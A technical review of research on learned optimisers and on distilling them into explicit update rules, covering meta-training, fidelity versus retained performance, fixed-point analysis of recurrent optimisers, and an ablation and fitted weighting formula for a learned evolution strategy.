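# Turning learned optimisers into readable rules, and how much performance the rules keep

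## What a learned optimiser is, and how a simplified copy is tested

A learned optimiser is a procedure for training neural networks in which a second, usually much smaller, neural network computes the updates. Nearly all practical training instead uses short formulas that people worked out by hand, the best known being Adam. Learned optimisers have beaten such formulas in many published comparisons, but it is hard to see how, because the procedure is encoded in trained weights, which number from a couple of hundred to tens of thousands or more. Several research groups have therefore tried to work out what a trained optimiser does, write that down as an explicit rule, and run the rule to find out how much of the performance it keeps.

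### Update rules written by hand

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient g gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slope:

θ ← θ − α g

The learning rate α sets the length of the step. This rule has no memory. Momentum adds some, in the form of a running total m in which old gradients fade by a factor β at every step:

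m ← β m + g
θ ← θ − α m

With β = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has about a third of its original weight. Gradients add up when they keep pointing the same way and mostly cancel when they flip back and forth.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a second running average, of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
θ ← θ − α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here t counts the steps, and m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for both averages starting at zero. The default settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Because of the division, the step barely depends on the scale of the gradients, so multiplying every gradient by 100 leaves it practically unchanged. Kingma and Ba also derived from the formula that a step is hardly ever much longer than α.

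*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme that fits all these rules. Each rule has a state, a function that updates the state from the newest gradient, and a readout that turns the state into a change to the parameter. Momentum's state is one number per parameter and Adam's is two, and a person chose the function in both cases.

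### A network in place of the formula

In the modern form of the learned optimiser, a network takes over that function. Researchers had experimented with learned update rules since about 1990, but the version that later work builds on comes from Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. They replaced the formula with

θ ← θ + u(g, h; φ)

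where u is the network's output, h its state and φ its weights. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, with two layers of 20 units. One copy runs for every parameter in training. The copies share φ but each has its own state, which keeps the network itself tiny and makes the memory bill large: two layers of 20 units, with two stored values per unit, come to 80 numbers per parameter against Adam's two.

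On random ten-dimensional quadratic functions, and on a small classifier of handwritten digits, this optimiser beat gradient descent, RMSprop, Adam and Nesterov's version of momentum, each with a tuned learning rate. It still beat them when the classifier had 40 hidden units instead of 20, but it failed when the classifier used ReLU, another common nonlinearity, instead of sigmoid activations. Problems of the kind an optimiser trained on are called in-distribution, and other kinds are called out-of-distribution. The wider classifier is a mild case of an out-of-distribution problem.

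### Meta-training

Finding good values for φ is called meta-training, and it has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the optimiser works on one problem, the inner task, for a number of steps. The outer loop then changes φ to improve the next inner run. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored a run by the sum of the losses at all its steps, averaged over tasks. Scoring only the last step would match the real goal more closely, but only that step would then supply a training signal.

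One way to improve φ is to differentiate that score by treating the whole inner run as one long computation (an "unrolled" run) and propagating gradients back through every step. The memory required grows in proportion to the length of the run. Worse, the gradients can explode. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) showed why, using the simplest possible learned optimiser, whose only weight is a learning rate. The derivative of the final loss contains a product with one factor per inner step, and if the factors exceed 1 in size, the product grows exponentially.

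Cutting the run into short windows reduces this problem but biases the result. In one test, Metz and colleagues started Adam close to its best learning rate, then adjusted the rate using gradients from short windows. The learning rate drifted down, the loss went up, and the sum of the short-window gradients was negatively correlated with the true gradient.

An evolution strategy needs no derivatives. It samples candidates around a mean, scores them, and moves the mean towards the better ones. In meta-training the mean is φ and each candidate is a slightly perturbed copy of it. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, write the basic estimate of the gradient as

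ĝ = (1 / Nσ²) Σ εᵢ L(φ + εᵢ)

where N is the number of candidates, εᵢ a random perturbation of spread σ, and L the score of the run, lower being better. The outer loop steps against ĝ. Memory no longer depends on the length of the run, and averaging over perturbations smooths out the jagged surface that makes plain gradients explode. Short windows would still bring the bias back. Vicol and colleagues removed it by adding up each candidate's perturbations from window to window and using the total in place of εᵢ.

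Meta-training with that variant now takes little compute. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) used it to train an update rule in 4.5 GPU-hours, with windows of 50 steps. VeLO, a general-purpose learned optimiser from 2022, took 4,000 TPU-months to train.

### Why anyone wants a formula back

The most concrete reason is that learned optimisers can need much more memory and time than Adam. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), whose design aims at lightness, measured 301 MB of optimiser state on a small BERT language model in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, where Adam needed 35 MB. In *PyLO*, Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025) timed one step on a language model of 355 million parameters. Adam's update took 20 milliseconds and two learned optimisers took 284 and 319, on top of about 590 for computing the gradient. Without hand-written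 GPU code, the two learned optimisers needed well over two seconds.

The argument about computing resources is weaker than it used to be, though. An update takes the same time however much data goes into each gradient, so it takes up a smaller share of the training step as batches grow. Janson and colleagues split the update across four GPUs and brought the time for the whole training step to within 9% and 13% of Adam's on a smaller model. A formula can also need a lot of memory, since one that refers to the last 20 gradients has to store all 20.

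Better engineering will not remove the need for rules that people can analyse. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, point out that people can explain, troubleshoot and prove things about a symbolic rule. For example, a few lines of algebra are enough to derive the bound on Adam's step, but no one can derive such a bound by looking at the weights of an LSTM.

Such algebra would help most in predicting failures. Janson and colleagues trained an image classifier with a learned optimiser whose meta-training runs had lasted 1,000 steps. Training worked for 65,000 steps and then diverged. With a formula, they could at least have checked beforehand what happens to the update as the step count grows.

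Zheng and colleagues also hope that a formula, with few constants to retune, will carry over to new and larger problems. It may, but a network can also carry over to larger problems. Moudgil and colleagues kept their rule as a network and, with a hand-tuned step size, used it to train a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its meta-training.

### Fidelity and retained performance

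Distillation means training or writing a simpler system to reproduce a more complicated one, called the teacher. Here the teacher is the learned optimiser, and the result is a distilled rule, which is an explicit formula or short algorithm. One example is the "discovered evolution strategy", which researchers wrote down after analysing a learned evolution strategy. A common method is to run the teacher on some inner tasks, record its inputs and the updates it produces, and look for an expression that fits the recorded data.

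The rule can then be judged on fidelity and retained performance. Fidelity is how closely the rule's updates match the teacher's on the same inputs. Retained performance is how well the rule solves inner tasks when it replaces the teacher, compared with how well the teacher solves them.

Experience with ordinary networks suggests measuring a copy's agreement with the original separately from its performance. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled an image classifier (the teacher) into a second network of the same design (the student). As they added data for the copying, the student agreed with the teacher more often, but its test accuracy fell. The student had been more accurate than the teacher, which a perfect copy could not be. When they used a stronger teacher made of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. For language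 models solving mathematical problems, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, report no statistically significant link between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

Another reason to expect a gap is that an optimiser's mistakes affect its later inputs, unlike a classifier's. Each mistake changes the point at which the rule receives its next gradient, so the rule soon works on inputs that never occurred in the teacher's record.

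An invented case shows how badly a close copy can perform. Suppose the teacher is gradient descent with step size α on the one-parameter loss ½λθ², so that each step multiplies θ by 1 − αλ. If αλ = 1.99, θ changes sign and shrinks by 1% at each step, and after 1,000 steps it is about 23,000 times smaller. A copy whose steps are exactly 1% too long has a squared error of only 0.01% of the teacher's squared updates, so it would pass any test of fidelity. But each of its steps multiplies θ by about −1.01, and after 1,000 steps θ is about 19,000 times larger than at the start.

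Real training is rarely so close to the edge, but something similar happens. In 2018, Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a spread of 1%, holding all randomness fixed. Within 40 steps the runs had moved apart, and they ended at drastically different weights. The experiment shows that small differences can grow, but not that they usually do harm, because different weights can give the same loss and these learning rates are about 150 times Adam's default.

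Low fidelity can be harmless or easy to fix. A rule whose updates are all half the size of the teacher's matches them poorly, but doubling one constant fixes this. Random errors that average to zero largely cancel out over a long run, as gradient noise does. A rule may also differ from the teacher only on rare inputs or in directions where the loss is flat.

High fidelity can also be a coincidence. Stanton and colleagues warn that two good classifiers agree on many examples because both are right. As a control, they measured the teacher's agreement with a student of another, independently trained teacher. The same caution applies to optimisers, since any two sensible ones move roughly downhill. A fair test of a distilled rule is whether it matches the teacher better than plain Adam does.

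### Two measures of what a copy keeps

The simplest measure of retained performance is the ratio of final losses, the distilled rule's divided by the teacher's. The other is the share that the rule keeps of the teacher's lead over a hand-designed baseline:

share kept = (baseline loss − distilled loss) / (baseline loss − teacher loss)

The comparisons in the following sections use this share. It was calculated for this report from published losses and is not a standard metric in the field.

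In a made-up example, tuned Adam reaches a loss of 0.50, the teacher 0.30 and the distilled rule 0.34. The teacher beats Adam by 0.20 and the rule beats it by 0.16, so the rule keeps 80% of the teacher's lead. This share is above 100% if the rule beats the teacher and below zero if it does worse than Adam. The ratio of the rule's loss to the teacher's, here 1.13, can't show whether the rule beats Adam because it leaves out Adam's loss. The ratio also depends on the zero point of the loss scale, so adding 1 to all three losses lowers it to 1.03, while the share stays at 80%.

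The price is that everything now depends on the baseline. Here are the same invented teacher and rule against baselines of increasing quality:

| Baseline loss | Teacher's lead | Share the rule keeps | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 80% | 1.13 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 60% | 1.13 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 20% | 1.13 |
| 0.31 | 0.01 | −300% | 1.13 |

The last row is realistic. On the 355-million-parameter language model, Janson and colleagues measured final losses of 2.89 for VeLO and 2.91 for Adam with a tuned schedule. A copy of VeLO that reached 2.90 would keep half of VeLO's lead over Adam, and one that reached 2.92 would score minus 50%. When the lead is this small, the share is mostly noise, and the raw losses are more informative.

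The teacher is also not always trained to minimise final loss. Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained theirs on the average loss over the run. On one of their tasks, the learned optimiser had a lower average loss than momentum, but momentum was still reducing the loss late in training.

Researchers vary widely in how thoroughly they tune the baselines. Maheswaranathan and colleagues picked settings for each hand-designed optimiser from 2,500 random samples per task. Andrychowicz and colleagues tuned the learning rate and left the other constants at their defaults. Metz, Freeman and colleagues, in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022), tried 1,000 configurations per task of NAdamW, a relative of Adam, varying eight constants including the learning-rate schedule. They found that this search "dramatically outperforms" tuning the learning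 rate alone. Choi and colleagues tuned nothing, because they wanted to compare optimisers as they come out of the box. Their learned optimiser, with Adam still handling the embedding and output layers, ended at 3.463 on the small BERT model against 3.810 for Adam throughout, but nobody knows how much of that gap tuning Adam would close.

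## Inspecting the optimiser's internal states

A recurrent learned optimiser keeps all its information about past gradients in its state, a list of numbers that anyone can record while it trains a network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) recorded these numbers and worked out how they produce familiar effects such as momentum. Their study still appears to be the most detailed of its kind.

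### Four optimisers for four tasks

They trained a separate optimiser for each of four tasks. One was linear regression on random data, where the loss is a simple bowl. Another was the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem whose minimum lies in a narrow curved valley:

f(x, y) = (1 − x)² + 100 (y − x²)²

The other two tasks were to train a network with 8,577 parameters to separate two interlocking crescents of points (the "two moons"), and to train a convolutional network with 82,250 parameters to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Only the MNIST task had noisy gradients, because each gradient came from a batch of 100 images.

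Each optimiser was a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, followed by a weighted sum that turned the GRU's state into an update. One copy ran for every parameter, and its only input was that parameter's gradient, so it had no access to the step number, the loss or the parameter's layer. Any behaviour that looks like a schedule or layer-specific tuning must therefore come from the gradients or the state.

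Meta-training backpropagated through entire runs of 200 steps, which avoids the bias of short windows. Training each optimiser took a few hours on a single TPU core. On 64 new problems per task, each learned optimiser had a lower average loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam. But the search over 2,500 settings for these baselines covered only the learning rate and the decay constants. The baselines lacked learning-rate schedules and clipping of large gradients, both of which were found in the learned optimisers. Some of the lead may therefore come from features that a person could have added to momentum in a line or two of code.

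### Plotting the update against the gradient

Their first tool is a plot. They freeze the state h, feed in a range of gradients g and record the change in the parameter for each one. They call the resulting curve the update function:

Δθ = w · F(h, g)

F is the function that computes the GRU's next state, and w holds the weights of the final sum. The state may have many dimensions, but this curve has one input and one output, so it is easy to compare with the same curve for a known optimiser.

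For gradient descent, the curve is a straight line through the origin with slope −α. Clipping flattens the line at both ends. Momentum moves the whole line up or down, because the velocity adds the same amount to the step whatever the new gradient is. RMSProp, which divides by a running average of gradient size, makes the line steeper or shallower. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the learned optimisers' curves were always straight in the middle, so they took the steepness at g = 0 as the optimiser's "effective learning rate" in that state.

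### Fixed points and timescales

An update function describes the optimiser at a single step. To find out how the state changes from step to step, the researchers looked for fixed points. A fixed point is a state h* that doesn't change while the gradient stays at some value g*, so h* = F(h*, g*), where F computes the next state. They found these points numerically by searching for states h that minimise ½‖F(h, g*) − h‖².

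Close to a fixed point, a smooth function is nearly linear. Around a fixed point for g* = 0, this gives

F(h, g) ≈ h* + J (h − h*) + b g

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each number in the state affects each number in the next state, and b describes how the gradient enters. The matrix mixes all the numbers together. Switching to coordinates based on its eigenvectors separates them again, and each new coordinate vⱼ then follows an equation of its own:

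vⱼ ← βⱼ vⱼ + αⱼ g + constant

Here βⱼ is the j-th eigenvalue of J. Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum. So near a fixed point, a GRU with N units works like momentum with N different decay rates, an existing method called aggregated momentum.

Take an eigenvalue of 0.9, with αⱼ = 1 and the constant at zero, and suppose that a single gradient of 1 arrives, followed by zeros. The coordinate goes to 1, then to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. After seven steps it is below a half. All these values together add up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, which is also the level that the coordinate would approach if the gradient stayed at 1. Other eigenvalues give very different memories:

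| Eigenvalue | Left after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Sum over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.001 | practically 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |

Most of the N coordinates may not affect training. A coordinate matters only if the gradient influences it and the final sum includes it.

The linear approximation also depends on the state being close to a fixed point. On the first three tasks the state did converge, and the states from all test problems ended up at the same point. But the state converges as the gradients shrink, so the approximation is most accurate late in a run and least accurate near the start, when the loss is high and improvements would lower the average loss most.

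### Momentum, and the one rule they ran

On the Rosenbrock task, one eigenvalue stood out from the rest and had a large learning rate. The dynamics around the fixed point lay roughly along a line, and moving the state along this line shifted the update function up or down, as in ordinary momentum. The optimisers for linear regression and two moons were similar, with one or two such directions. On MNIST the effect was spread over several directions, so the optimiser seems to use several decay rates at once.

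The optimiser that Maheswaranathan and colleagues explained most fully was one for linear regression, which performed exactly as well as tuned momentum. Nearly all the variation in its state lay along one direction. The decay rate and learning rate of that direction matched the best settings for momentum, which can be derived analytically. When they ran this one coordinate alone as an optimiser, it behaved almost exactly like the full network.

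This was the only distilled rule in the study that replaced its teacher, and its fidelity was almost perfect. But the teacher performed no better than momentum, so the share of its lead that the rule kept is undefined. With more meta-training, the network began to beat momentum, but the study includes no extracted rule for whatever the network had added by then.

### Soft clipping

On all four tasks, the update function stopped growing in proportion to the gradient once gradients became large. Some levelling off is unavoidable in any optimiser whose update is a weighted sum of a GRU's state, because the numbers in that state are bounded. Meta-training can only change where the curve levels off relative to the gradients that actually occur. On linear regression, nearly all gradients fell in the straight part of the curve, while on the Rosenbrock task a small but noticeable fraction fell in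 the flat part.

Clipping suits the Rosenbrock function. The function's slope in the x direction is −2 at the point (0, 0) but 4,002 at (2, −1), a corner of the region in which the runs start. With a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent would move x by 0.002 from the first point and by 4 from the second, which is the full width of the region. An optimiser that caps its steps can use a higher learning rate in the valley. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that the learned optimiser caps its steps for this reason.

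On MNIST, once the gradient exceeded a certain size, larger gradients produced smaller updates. Optimisers trained from several random seeds all behaved this way, and the purpose of this behaviour, if any, is unknown. A distilled rule with ordinary clipping would not reproduce it.

### A schedule without a step counter

An optimiser's state can change even when the gradient is zero. On linear regression and MNIST, Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed in only zero gradients, and the state moved from its starting value to a fixed point. It moved in directions that don't affect the final sum, so the parameters stayed the same. But the slope of the update function changed along the way, and the effective learning rate first rose and then fell, much like hand-written warm-up and decay schedules.

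The state's position along this path effectively serves as a step counter. The Rosenbrock and two-moons optimisers showed no clear schedule. For the two optimisers that did, the measurement comes from a run without gradients. In real training, gradients also change the state, and the plot can't show how much of the schedule remains when they do.

### Smaller steps after large gradients

The next mechanism appears when the gradient is held at values other than zero. Each value has its own fixed point, and together these points form an S-shaped curve, with large positive gradients at one end, large negative ones at the other, and zero in the middle. If several large gradients of the same sign arrive in a row, the state moves towards one end of the curve, where the update function is shallower, so the effective learning rate falls.

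The result resembles RMSProp, but the two would probably behave differently when gradients keep changing sign. RMSProp averages squared gradients, so gradients that alternate between +10 and −10 lower its learning rate as much as a steady 10. On the S-curve, positive and negative gradients move the state in opposite directions, so alternating gradients should largely cancel and leave the learning rate high. This is inferred from the shape of the curve, not measured, but it would matter whenever a parameter bounces from one side of a valley to the other.

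The lowest learning rates, at the ends of the S, roughly matched the best constant rate for momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that this is because a constant rate has to be safe even for the largest gradient, whereas the learned optimiser can raise its rate when gradients are small. This ability to adjust presumably accounts for some of the learned optimiser's lead.

The fixed point in the middle of the S is the one around which the momentum line was found. Small movements of the state shift the update function, and larger ones along the S also make it shallower. The same few numbers seem to store both the velocity and the learning rate. A hand-written formula with a separate term for each would lose this connection, and it is not obvious how much performance it would lose as a result.

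The MNIST optimiser adapted its learning rate in another way. When the gradient was zero, its state could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points, and the effective learning rate varied a lot along that line. Shifts along the line have an eigenvalue of 1, as in the last row of the table above, so they do not fade. Each parameter can therefore keep its own learning rate until gradients move its state.

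### Different rates for different layers

The researchers also averaged the same optimiser's states by layer and type of parameter in the MNIST network, and the averages followed separate paths. Biases (the constants added to each unit's input) had much lower effective learning rates than weights, and later layers had higher rates than earlier ones.

The GRU receives only gradients, so it must get this information from them. At the start of training, biases in the later layers have larger gradients than weights do, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues think this is a plausible cue. They stress that the finding is correlational, because the GRU may be responding to some other quantity that varies with depth or parameter type.

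The optimiser may give biases a lower learning rate because it lowers the rate after large gradients and bias gradients are larger than weight gradients, not because it has a separate mechanism for biases. One could test this by scaling the bias gradients down to the size of the weight gradients and checking whether the internal states for biases and weights then follow the same path.

### From mechanisms to a rule

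Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the mechanisms work together. They also did not switch off any mechanism to see how much worse the optimiser became. So we know that the schedule exists, for example, but not how much of the lead over momentum it accounts for.

The evidence is also narrow because the analysis covered only the best optimiser for each task, on the kind of problem it had trained on. Even among these four, the MNIST optimiser differed considerably from the other three in its momentum, clipping and learning-rate adaptation. It was also the only one that had to handle noisy gradients, which occur in nearly all practical training.

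Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested an extracted rule against the network only in the momentum example. They suggest that someone might distil a compact optimiser from the mechanisms, perhaps by symbolic regression. Zheng and colleagues used symbolic regression on their own learned optimisers the following year.

### An optimiser that works without gradients

Simons (2023), in *The Training of Neural Networks that can Train Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, analysed an optimiser that doesn't receive the gradient. Small networks are placed at each stage of the trained network's calculation. They pass numbers, called messages, backwards from the loss towards the inputs, and another small network turns the messages into weight changes.

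Simons first worked out what each small network would have to compute for the whole system to equal gradient descent:

- At the loss, the derivative of the loss.
- At an activation function, the incoming message times the slope of that function.
- At a weight, the incoming message times the weight.
- For the weight change, the learning rate times the message times the input to that weight.

These are the steps of backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients. If a message is a single number, each learned function has two inputs and one output, and Simons could plot it as a surface next to the surface for gradient descent.

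The optimiser had learned to train a small network to fit sine waves. Its function for passing messages through a weight was very close to multiplication. The functions for the loss and the weight change both had the wrong sign. These errors cancel, so comparing the functions one by one would have marked both as failures. The slope of the ReLU activation function is exactly zero for negative inputs, but the learned version returned other values there. Simons concluded that the optimiser had learned an imprecise form of gradient descent that works only for a certain range of inputs.

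The performance figures make the description of the optimiser as gradient descent less convincing. Over runs of 200 steps, the learned optimiser beat gradient descent with a tuned learning rate, though not tuned Adam. If gradient descent is both the distilled rule and the baseline, the rule keeps none of the learned optimiser's lead. Unless the learning rate was tuned too coarsely, that lead must come from the ways the optimiser differs from gradient descent, which the description treats as imprecision. Simons also expected gradient descent to overtake the learned optimiser in longer runs.

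The optimiser that Simons could plot was one of the weaker ones, and longer messages gave much better results. With messages of 24 numbers, the system learned to train a digit classifier about as fast as tuned Adam over short runs. It can't be using momentum, because this version stores nothing between steps. Simons suspects that it speeds up training in a fundamentally different way, but functions with dozens of inputs can't be shown on a surface plot, and the thesis does not establish how it works.

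### The state and the parameters together

The fixed-point analysis treats the gradient as an external input. In training, the gradient also depends on the optimiser's state, because the state affects the parameters at which the gradient is computed. For example, in momentum with β = 0.9 on the loss ½λθ², the state shrinks by 10% per step when there is no gradient. When αλ = 0.1, the state and θ oscillate together and shrink by about 5% per step. When αλ = 4, the eigenvalue of the state alone is still 0.9, but θ eventually changes sign and grows by 50% at every step.

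In *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022) point out that one has to examine the stability of the optimiser and the network it trains together. They used eigenvalues to design an optimiser rather than to interpret an existing one. They started with a small network of 197 weights that reads moving averages of past gradients, which can't blow up on their own, instead of keeping a learned state. They then added a term from ordinary optimisers that pulls the update downhill, a penalty on large weights during meta-training, and a division that controls the step size.

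The new optimiser was meta-trained on runs of 2,000 steps and stayed stable for nearly a hundred times as many. The original network used the same kind of moving averages but diverged when run for longer than its meta-training runs. Training thus failed for Harrison and colleagues even though every number in the original network's state was easy to interpret. Matching the teacher's memory is therefore not enough to make a distilled rule stable.

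Later designs have kept the moving averages. VeLO takes the step number and momentum at several timescales as inputs, according to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), although it also runs an LSTM for each block of parameters. Celo2, by Moudgil and colleagues, also applies a small network to running statistics. Researchers don't have to recover the decay rates of these optimisers from a GRU's state, but how the network uses these statistics is still unclear. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied fixed-point analysis to such a system, and *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) still lists opaque internal states among the weaknesses of learned optimisers.

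### Studying the updates instead

Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, analysed the updates their optimisers produced rather than the hidden state. The optimisers followed the LSTM design of Andrychowicz and colleagues and learned to train small digit classifiers in runs of 200 steps.

Their main result concerns symmetries. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction and the gradient (g₁, g₂) must satisfy w₁g₁ − w₂g₂ = 0. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, for example, the gradient is proportional to (3, 2), and 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0. An optimiser that uses only the signs of the gradients moves along (1, 1) instead, which breaks the constraint because 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1. Networks with ReLU activations have this kind of symmetry at every hidden unit.

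The learned optimisers mostly broke such constraints by more than gradient descent or Adam did, and most strongly at the start, when the loss was falling fastest. Sobotka and colleagues then repeated the meta-training with a penalty for breaking the constraints, and stronger penalties produced slower optimisers.

This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that breaking symmetries is useful in itself. Clipping one weight's gradient but not its neighbour's breaks the constraint, and so does giving each parameter its own learning rate. A strong penalty therefore pushes the optimiser towards plain gradient descent, and may have slowed training simply by suppressing the mechanisms that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found.

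Some of their other measurements agree with the earlier study. The noise in the updates had fewer extreme values than the noise in the gradients, as expected from soft clipping. The updates were largest at the beginning and then became similar in size to Adam's. This is consistent with the warm-up on MNIST in the earlier study, because the size of an update depends on the gradient as well as the learning rate. On two of the three types of network, the loss started rising again after about 500 steps, well beyond the 200 steps of meta-training.

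Sobotka and colleagues also wonder whether moving along flat directions helps an optimiser reach a point where the loss falls more steeply. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (Zamir, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method with such moves built in behaves locally like Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. These moves can therefore speed up training when they are designed for that purpose, but no one has tested whether an LSTM trained from scratch uses them in the same way.

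## Ablating a learned evolution strategy and writing down what remains

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found several mechanisms in their optimisers but did not measure how much each one contributes. Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022) measured this for a learned optimiser with only two parts in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*. They replaced the parts with constants, found that one mattered much more than the other, and wrote a formula for that one. The resulting rule trained simulated robots about as well as the learned optimiser did.

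### An evolution strategy with two learned parts

Their optimiser is an evolution strategy, so it needs no gradients. For every parameter it keeps a mean m and a spread σ. In each round, or generation, it scores N candidates and gives each candidate xⱼ a recombination weight wⱼ. The weights add up to 1. Then it updates the mean and the spread:

new m = (1 − α_m) m + α_m Σ wⱼ xⱼ
new σ = (1 − α_σ) σ + α_σ √(Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − m)²)

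The mean moves towards the weighted average of the candidates, and the spread moves towards their typical distance from the old mean. In a hand-designed strategy, a person chooses the weights and the two learning rates, α_m and α_σ. A simple choice is to give the best half of the candidates equal weights and the rest zero.

In the learned evolution strategy, or LES, two small networks make these choices. The first one sets the recombination weights. It receives three features for each candidate:

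- the score, measured in standard deviations from the generation's average
- the rank, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5
- a yes-or-no flag for whether the candidate beats the best score so far

An attention layer, the building block of transformers, compares every candidate's features with every other's and gives each candidate a single number. A softmax then turns these numbers into weights by raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the sum of the results. The order of the candidates doesn't affect their weights, and the same network works for any number of candidates.

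The second network sets the learning rates for each parameter in each generation. Its inputs are the generation number and running averages of the search's recent movements over three timescales. The two networks together have fewer than 500 weights. The layer sizes in the published code add up to about 250 weights, with about 70 in the attention layer.

### Training on cheap functions, testing on robots

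Lange and colleagues meta-trained LES on standard test functions with 2 to 10 dimensions, including a simple bowl, the Rosenbrock valley and surfaces with many local minima. They shifted each function at random and added noise to the scores. To optimise the networks' weights, they used CMA-ES, a hand-designed evolution strategy, for 1,500 generations. Each generation sampled 256 settings of the weights, and each setting was tested on 128 problems, with 50 generations of 16 candidates per problem. That comes to about 39 billion function evaluations, but the functions are so quick to compute that meta-training took about an hour.

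They then applied LES to problems with thousands of parameters. These were small image classifiers and eight tasks from the physics simulator Brax, in which a network with four hidden layers controls a robot such as a walker or an arm. LES generally beat the hand-designed evolution strategies they compared it with, so a distilled rule had an advantage to preserve, unlike in the momentum example of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, where the teacher only matched its baseline.

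The researchers searched for the best initial spread on every Brax task, for both LES and the baselines. But they tuned the learning rates of three baselines on only one task, a four-legged "ant", and reused them on the other seven. Some of LES's lead may come from this limited tuning.

### Replacing the networks with constants

In an ablation on the Brax tasks, Lange and colleagues replaced the learned weights with equal weights on the best half of the candidates. They also replaced the learned learning rates with α_m = 1 and α_σ = 0.1.

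| Recombination weights | Learning rates | Performance against full LES |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Significantly worse |
| Fixed | Learned | Worse |
| Learned | Fixed | Not significantly worse |

The plots of the learning rates suggest why the second network is dispensable. It adjusted the rates at the start of a run, but they soon settled at constant values, so replacing the network with constants should have little effect on performance.

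According to the paper's introduction, however, "all neural network components have a positive effect on the early performance". Both findings can be true, because the second network may speed up the first generations, when its output still varies, without affecting the later result much. Five runs per version would also be too few to detect a small benefit, so "not significantly worse" does not mean that the network has no benefit.

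The second network may even do harm on long runs. Lange and colleagues observed that it can work poorly on runs much longer than those in meta-training, although they had tried to prevent this by starting the generation counter at a random value of up to 2,000.

### A formula for the weights

To see what the attention layer does, they gave it random scores for 256 candidates and plotted the weights against the ranks. The points lay close to a smooth curve, which they described with this formula:

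wⱼ = softmax(20 × [1 − sigmoid(β × (rank(j)/N − 0.5))])

The best candidate has rank 1. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and β, the "temperature", sets how steeply. The best fit was β ≈ 12.5.

Take 16 candidates. For the best one, rank/N − 0.5 is −0.4375. Multiplying by 12.5 gives −5.47, the sigmoid of which is 0.004, so the number that goes into the softmax is 19.92. For the sixth-best candidate, the same steps give 16.53. The difference is 3.38, so the sixth candidate gets e^−3.38, or about 3%, of the best one's weight. The eighth gets about one part in 20,000. Here are all the weights, next to two hand-designed schemes:

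| Rank | Fitted formula | Equal weights on the best half | Usual CMA-ES default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 7 | under 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.03 |
| 8 | under 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| 9 to 16 | practically 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted formula gives 93% of the weight to the best four candidates, while equal weights on the best half give them 50%. A common summary of a weighting scheme is 1/Σwⱼ², the number of equally weighted candidates that would average out noise just as well. It is 4.2 for the formula and 8 for equal weights on the best half.

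The last column makes the formula look less novel. CMA-ES has long used graded weights that decline in a similar way. For 16 candidates, they are proportional to ln 8.5 − ln(rank) and have an effective number of 4.8. The ablation shows that the learned weights beat equal ones, which many strategies had already abandoned, but not that they beat hand-designed graded weights. One of the Brax baselines, sep-CMA-ES, normally uses graded weights too, but it also adapts its spread differently, so its results can't isolate the effect of the weights. A fairer test would swap in the CMA-ES weights and keep the rest of the rule fixed.

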